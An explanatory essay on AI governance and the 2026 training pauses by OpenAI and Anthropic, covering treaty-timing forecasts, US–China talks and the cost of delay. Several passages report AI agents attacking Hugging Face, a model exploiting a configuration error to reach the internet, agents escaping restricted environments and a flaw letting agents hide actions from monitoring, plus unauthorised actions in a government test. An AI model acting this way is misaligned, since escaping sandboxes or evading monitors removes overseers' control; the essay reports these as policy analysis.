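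In September 2024, governments at the United Nations promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue. UN Today reports that the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel can advise governments and the Dialogue brings them together, but neither can make binding rules. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the UN could do much more at present. They warn that its search for consensus could reduce any AI text to what the least willing government will accept.

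The United States and China have taken several small steps on AI, but they have not agreed to limit what their companies build. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. In November 2024 the two presidents declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November.

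### A forecast of four years

In a 2023 post on an online forum, an AI governance researcher forecast how long the United States and China would take to sign a much stronger agreement. It would prohibit large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals, and inspectors would check compliance. The researcher expected the two countries to sign about four years after leaders and the public became so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures were politically possible, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight years.

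The estimate comes from five reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to judge a new one.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Inspection agreements between the IAEA and richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Agreements among several countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
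| Those among them that concerned security and came from a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

Multiplying each average by its weight and adding the results gives 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96 = 4.54 years. The forecaster shortened this to four years, mainly because they assumed frightened leaders would negotiate faster than usual. They would have shortened it further, but leaders might deliberately go slowly until they knew which safety measures worked best, and some months would pass between the first alarm and the first formal meeting.

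The inspection agreements have a large effect on the result. Without them, the average is 3.3 years. They are also measured differently, from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement entered into force, while the other four classes are measured only to signature. Counting to entry into force may be more realistic for an AI treaty that depends on inspectors. The forecaster disagreed, giving a 70% chance that governments would put the agreement into force, or mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing. The Council of Europe's convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature, though none of its signatories had signed in fear of a catastrophe.

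Events since 2023 hardly test the forecast, because it counts from when leaders become worried enough to accept drastic measures, and nobody can say when that is. Another writer estimated in 2023 that there was a 44% chance that American policy elites had already reached that point, and somewhat more than an even chance that Chinese ones had. If both had, a signed agreement would be most likely around 2027, but by autumn 2026 the two governments had not begun negotiating limits on training. If they reached it only with the summit of September 2026, the central estimate moves to 2030 and the range to between 2028 and 2034. They may not have reached it yet, since Trump still objects to strict rules. This definition makes the date hard to settle, because the main evidence that leaders were worried enough would be that they had started to negotiate such measures.

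The four-year figure also assumes that the talks succeed. The forecaster put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, even if leaders were alarmed and campaigners were pushing hard. The forecaster got this by multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to propose by a 70% chance that China would then negotiate seriously. If every serious negotiation ended in a signed agreement, the estimates would combine as follows.

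| Years since leaders became alarmed | Successful talks finished by then | Chance of a signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

On these figures, an agreement within four years is unlikely even after governments take the danger seriously. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from a slowdown would almost never be enough to negotiate such a treaty from the beginning, but it could be enough to finish one already well under way.

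### What an average duration leaves out

As with the climate talks, how long the AI Act took depends on where the count starts. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) traces the process back to a Commission paper of 2018, six years before the Act entered into force. The Act took less than four years from October 2020, when the EU's leaders asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and 20 months from December 2022, when the member governments had agreed on their own position. The six-year figure is the relevant one for a country that has not yet started thinking about AI law, and the 20-month figure for one that already has a draft.

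The averages also leave out failed talks, because the five reference classes contain only agreements that governments concluded. The talks on the Baruch Plan, for example, lasted more than three years and produced nothing, so they are not counted in the average. Ongoing negotiations are also missing, and these are more likely to be slow. A government deciding whether to wait for an agreement needs to know how often talks succeed as well as how long the successful ones took. The forecaster searched for data on the share of proposed agreements that are ever concluded and found none, so the 40% is based on judgement.

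The five classes also overlap. Security agreements proposed by great powers are also agreements among several countries, and some nuclear treaties may appear in three classes. The five averages therefore contain less information than five independent ones would, and the range of uncertainty is wider than it looks. The forecaster recognised this and tried to use judgement to adjust for it.

The pandemic agreement is a useful recent case because people were clearly afraid. In March 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, more than twenty national leaders called for a treaty to prepare for the next one. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) opened formal talks that December, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted an agreement in May 2025. This was just over four years after the leaders' appeal, very close to the forecast for AI.

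The agreement was still not ready to sign. Governments had not settled how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, so they gave themselves another year to write an annex on it. No country could sign until they had adopted the annex, and 60 would then have to ratify the agreement for it to take effect. The United States had left the talks in January 2025. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues add that provisions on fair access to vaccines and on funding are either missing from the agreement or non-binding. A pandemic that killed millions of people did not produce a signed treaty within five years, so the assumption that fear speeds up negotiation needs some qualification.

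In other cases, fear has led governments to agree faster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by April 2009 the leading economies had created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system. The board was largely an existing forum, founded in 1999, with new members and a stronger mandate. An average that mixes crises with ordinary diplomacy can therefore be a poor estimate for both. An AI agreement might take a few months after a shock that governments had prepared for, or far more than four years if no shock comes.

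### Drafting an agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues base a plan on this difference. In March 2026, they argued that binding agreement on frontier AI was close to impossible under current conditions. The American government was shielding its industry from regulation, China could not accept outside access to its models, and smaller powers cared more about getting the technology than about restricting it. A serious accident could change those positions, but only briefly, before attention moved on. They therefore want governments to write the agreements now and keep them ready.

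One comparison of three crises examines when a shock leads to lasting rules. It credits the response to the financial crisis with four advantages: the harm fell on all the major powers, institutions already existed, people agreed on what had gone wrong, and someone had the authority to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, also led to stronger national cyber agencies, because experts trusted one another and could cooperate informally. COVID-19 was larger than either, but governments argued over where it came from and whom to blame, and the WHO had no power to enforce anything.

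Three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how often crises produce good rules. But Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately include a case that failed, which the five reference classes do not. Their conditions also suggest that an AI accident would be least helpful if it harmed only one country. If an American model damaged Chinese infrastructure, for example, the two governments might accuse each other instead of negotiating. An AI failure that hit banks in both countries on the same day would be a better basis for an agreement.

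For a ready-made agreement, governments would need to settle the scope, the main duties and how to check compliance in advance. The rest would be in separate parts, so that negotiators could use the ones that suited the accident. Existing bodies would carry out the agreement where possible. Governments could also agree beforehand on "red lines", such as AI assistance in designing biological weapons, that would trigger an emergency procedure. All this is easier to discuss in advance because nobody has to pay for carrying it out yet.

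Their main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced some ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments proposed the first drafts in 2009, seven years earlier. A draft backed by the United States was ready years before enough countries would accept it, but the process went quickly once the politics changed. A finished draft saves time only once enough countries are willing to agree, and only if the treaty's members are still meeting. AI has no comparable treaty to amend.

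The plan could help after an accident on the scale of a financial crisis, but not after one that people cannot recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues do not treat crises as desirable, and some of their proposals would be useful without one. They recommend emergency channels between governments, modelled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The US–China channel of September 2026 resembles this. It came about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the timing does not prove that the attack prompted it.

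### Whether governments want an agreement at all

Anyone who forecasts how long negotiations will take assumes that there is an agreement all sides would accept. Anton Leicht doubts this in his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks countries' incentives are incompatible, and that many AI safety advocates wrongly treat international governance as a coordination problem, a matter of arranging basically compatible incentives. In his view, the United States can regulate its own companies without help, wants nothing from other countries on AI policy, and would distrust any plan that China supported. Smaller powers have little to bargain with, and the leading countries could read their proposals as attempts to catch up.

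Leicht cites the American chip-export rules of January 2025 as evidence that governments did not take AI seriously. The rules sorted countries into three groups, and only the most favoured could buy advanced chips freely. India and much of eastern Europe were outside that group, but Leicht saw little of the hard bargaining he would have expected from governments that understood the stakes. This is weak evidence, because the rules came from an administration in its last week in office and its successor dropped them in May. Governments that waited may have correctly judged that the rules would not last.

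Leicht's argument about timing is stronger. Negotiating a treaty takes months or years, and meanwhile governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. After ChatGPT, heads of government came to see AI as a matter of economic strategy, and they had little reason to respect compromises that junior officials had made for other purposes. Leicht says the law almost failed as a result. An international treaty would go through several such changes during negotiation, and each could reopen terms already agreed. If he is right, longer talks are less likely to succeed, and the average time taken to negotiate treaties on more stable subjects will be too optimistic an estimate for AI.

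Leicht expects agreements to be narrow and to come in response to events. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships after Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need to continue it. He also cites the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which he notes did not last. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he wants experts to have proposals ready. They also want governments to agree on the core of a treaty beforehand, but Leicht expects governments to abandon whatever they agree on now. He would keep short texts ready, each of which a leader could adopt at short notice without accepting a whole system.

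Developments since his essay fit this expectation better than they fit the hope for a comprehensive treaty. The EU has delayed the most burdensome part of its law, and the United States and China have set up a channel for incidents. But the channel is slight evidence against his view of American interests, since the United States did turn out to want something from China on AI.

### How far AI could move in the meantime

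Four years would be a long time for AI. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles 12 times in four years (48 months) and grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 6.9 times in that period and grows by a factor of about 116.

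| Time spent deliberating | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, the pause requested in 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 3 years 3 months, the AI Act from proposal to force | 860 times | 48 times |
| 4 years, the forecast for a treaty | 4,096 times | 116 times |
| 8 years, the slow end of that forecast | 17 million times | 13,000 times |

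If AI systems could do tasks that take a person an hour when talks began, then four years later the slower rate would bring them to tasks that take about three weeks, and the faster rate to tasks that take about two years. This calculation illustrates a gap in speed and is not a forecast, since eight years at the faster rate would give a task 17 million times as long as the first, which would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and nobody knows how long either rate will continue. Danger also does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length.

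When an AI agreement takes years to negotiate, a list of dangerous abilities may be out of date before governments sign it, but a right to inspect laboratories would still be useful. Governments that expect long negotiations therefore have reason to agree first on procedures such as inspections.

### Whether AI could speed up deliberation

If AI speeds up AI development, it might also speed up agreement about AI. In the best-known trial, small groups of people in Britain used a system called the Habermas Machine to discuss political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the trial in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in 2024.

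Each participant first wrote an opinion. A language model used the opinions to draft several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings to select one. Participants criticised the selected statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion.

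A preference of 56% is only a modest advantage over a human mediator. But a machine can serve thousands of groups at once, and nobody could recruit that many trained mediators. This would mainly help public deliberation that is expensive to organise, such as citizens' assemblies. The researchers acknowledge that the system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. A company that develops frontier models built it, so people deliberating about how to regulate such companies would have good reason to want an independent version.

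AI can also help officials with paperwork. In May 2025 the British government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results almost identical to those of officials. The government was assessing its own product, but language models are well suited to this task. A similar tool could have helped officials sort the large record of the emergency cooling hearings of the 1970s.

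None of these trials involved governments bargaining with each other. Participants in the British experiments had nothing to lose by accepting a compromise, while a country that accepts one on AI may give up money or security. Much of the delay also comes after drafting, and using AI to help write a treaty will not make a government that is in no hurry ratify it sooner. The Council of Europe's drafters and ministers took about 22 months to produce the AI convention. If AI had halved that, it would have saved 11 of the 52 months that had passed by October 2026, and the treaty would still have been waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

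## Whether a delay in AI development would hold and be put to use

An AI treaty would probably take years, so any earlier delay has to come from companies or governments slowing down without one. Critics doubt that this would achieve much, because rivals would keep building and the company that stopped might waste the time. Several companies have slowed down briefly and partially since 2023, so there is now some evidence about both doubts.

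### The six months after the 2023 letter

No laboratory paused when the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt. In April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept extending GPT-4. In May Google released PaLM 2 and announced it was already training its successor, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta published the weights of Llama 2 a week later. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI the same month.

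No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months ended in September, but development continued. Google spent part of that time training such a model. In December it presented its largest Gemini model, which it said beat GPT-4 on most tests.

Deliberation sped up even though development did not pause. In July seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release, and Britain was preparing the first international summit on AI safety, held that November. Some of the political will that the letter's organisers had hoped to use did appear, but it produced promises and meetings rather than binding rules.

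### A pledge to pause, and its removal

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

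Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, after 29 months without announcing a pause under it. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Semafor, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

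A company that slows down alone faces the same problem as the country in the earlier example, whose rival may build while it waits. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Yet within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company and period | Length | What stopped | What rivals released around then |
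|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Meta's Muse Glimmer and xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | The same two models |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
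| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

OpenAI said it began the summer pause because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack capability in the company's own rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the time. Engineers isolated risky programs from the internet and from one another, and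 extended automatic monitoring to many more training runs. The new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, other research and customer products (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, it joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, so it was evidently not planning for a long slowdown.

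The two weeks were not enough. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software that many other companies use, including the data compression tool Brotli, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

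Outsiders could not check the repairs before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported that a pilot review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

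Anthropic's summer pause was even harder to follow from outside. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) links the pause to two incidents. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The company's statements are compatible, since a company can pause work that its rules allow. But both companies announced their summer pauses after the fact, so rivals did not hear about them in time to match them.

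The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was more deliberate. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic meant to use the delay to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve that model's alignment. According to Mynavi News, the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. It had begun to confine its most sensitive models to computers that few people can access, and was revising its training data. Small-scale research continued.

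Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now means losing roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. Google did not wait, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors seemed untroubled by the delay, but they may have been reacting to other news in the same essay, such as Anthropic's success in replacing outside software with its own.

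Safety may not have been the only motive. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions suspicions that the companies wanted to cut spending before selling shares or had run out of computing power. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation. Still, reassigning more than a hundred engineers would be a large sacrifice just to make an impression, and OpenAI's tests found real flaws.

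These episodes show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not whether it would hold back for a year while Google kept releasing models.

### The White House

A law could make every American company wait, but President Trump has refused to slow development. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States is ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

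On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends something like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Auditors could one day help verify a slowdown, but the accord does not call for one.

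The administration has shown more interest in vetting models. Siegler mentions a White House plan from August to check frontier models before companies release them widely. The plan would delay public use but not training. Lotz expects calls for restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts, but Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto.

### How much of its lead the United States would lose

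Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk concluded in December 2026 that a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than people assume, because Chinese developers depend on American progress.

The ChinaTalk analysis starts from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. That estimate compares release dates, and the analysis would add about two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer. The Institute for Progress looked at computing power instead. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute attributes the 6.5-month gap between this expected lead and the actual one to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger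 one. The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers can also buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, copy published methods and steal secrets.

We can use these figures to estimate how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as their Chinese rivals, and the lead from computing power alone would shrink from 13 months to just under 10. This assumes that past trends continue and that China obtains no more chips.

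Delaying the release of finished models might reduce the American lead over China even less. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by another six months, Chinese developers have to copy older models, so the gap may hardly change. But Amodei is worried about the growth of capabilities inside American laboratories, which delaying releases doesn't slow.

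One objection is that Chinese developers use their limited computing power more efficiently. A ChinaTalk article answers that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many improvements. A harder problem is that China appears to have copied most in coding, where it is also closest to the American frontier. The lead may matter most in coding, because AI systems need that skill more than any other for cyberattacks and for research on their successors.

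The argument also depends on Chinese developers continuing to copy. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow towards 13 or 14 months, but slowly, because China keeps what it has already learned. A later American slowdown would then slow China much less, because China would already be making progress by itself.

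The length of the delay matters too. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead even if China were not slowed at all. The delay of one or two years he hoped for in September could use up the whole lead. He wants to protect it by restricting exports of chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and says its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, doubts that one-sided restraint can last. He told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

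In response to Amodei's September essay, which called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, China's government dismissed the American proposals for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's warnings as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position, and also notes that a meaningful slowdown would need both countries. These reactions do not show that China would reject an agreement on equal terms, which nobody has formally offered. Chip restrictions give the United States room to slow down alone, but they also make it harder to persuade China to slow down.

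### When a delay is worth its cost

Even a delay that holds has a price, because people wait longer for the benefits. As a rule of thumb, a delay is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than the share of value lost by waiting. Suppose that advanced AI is worth V if it goes well and nothing after a disaster. The chance of disaster is p without the delay and q with it, and waiting loses a share s of the value. The delay pays if

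(1 − s) × (1 − q) > 1 − p, which is the same as p − q > s × (1 − q).

When q is small, the right-hand side is close to s. If disaster would be worse than never having the technology, an even smaller reduction is enough.

The following numbers are invented. Advanced AI is worth 100, the chance of disaster is 10%, and a delay loses 2% of the value.

| What happens | Sum | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.90 × 100 | 90.0 |
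| Delay, and safety work cuts the risk to 7% | 0.93 × 98 | 91.1 |
| Delay, but nobody uses the time and the risk stays at 10% | 0.90 × 98 | 88.2 |
| Delay, but a careless rival takes the lead and the risk rises to 12% | 0.88 × 98 | 86.2 |

If the company would either use the delay well or not use it at all, the delay would be worthwhile if the chance of good use exceeded 61%. If failure meant losing the lead to the careless rival, the chance of success would have to be at least 77%. So two people who agree about the danger and the benefits can still disagree about a delay, because one trusts the company to use the time and the other expects a rival to overtake it.

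The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay would lead to deaths that superintelligence could prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone, building it would raise their average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400).

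That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. In Bostrom's models of timing, risk can fall while people wait, and the best course is often to move quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That would let researchers spend the extra time on the system itself rather than on weaker ones. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

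About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would save nearly all of them, as he assumes, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of disaster by about three quarters of a percentage point to break even. A six-week delay, during which about 7 million people die, would have to lower it by less than a tenth of a point. These requirements are modest for anyone who puts the danger at 10% and expects safety work to make a difference, but impossible to meet for someone who puts it at 0.05%.

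The estimate of lost lives also assumes that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing and most diseases, for which there is no evidence yet, and that less powerful AI could not achieve much of the same. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. How long a delay is acceptable therefore depends far more on whether future generations count than on any estimate of AI progress.

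### Who could use the time

So far engineers have used almost all the time these delays provided. A company can move staff, isolate computers and retrain a model without asking anyone, which is why even 11 days were useful. Public deliberation takes longer to start because somebody has to convene it, give it a specific question and have the power to act on the answer.

Few institutions are ready to make use of a delay in AI development. In June Amodei wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures that kept options open or prepared governments to react quickly, such as transparency laws and export controls. He thought these were not enough. When OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer, it asked California to require companies to monitor frontier models during training, but no legislature could have considered the request in that time. Anthropic's six-week pause falls between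 an election and the first meeting of the new Congress in January 2027, so it will probably end before Congress can debate Amodei's five principles, let alone pass them.

Cambridge's review of gene splicing took seven months, even though the city council could appoint a board at once and turn its advice into law. A citizens' assembly on AI would need at least as long, and no body like the council is ready to act on its report. People who want a delay mainly for public debate therefore have reason to set up the assembly or regulator before the delay begins. Otherwise, deciding who should deliberate will take up much of it. People who want a delay to improve security or alignment have less reason to wait, because the staff who would do the work are already in place.

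Outside evaluators are the closest thing to a public institution that could make use of a short delay. Anthropic has begun working with them, and they can examine a model while the company is still deciding what to do with it. They can tell the public what they find, but they cannot decide how much risk the public should accept. In January Anthropic itself will judge whether its security and alignment have improved enough for training to begin.
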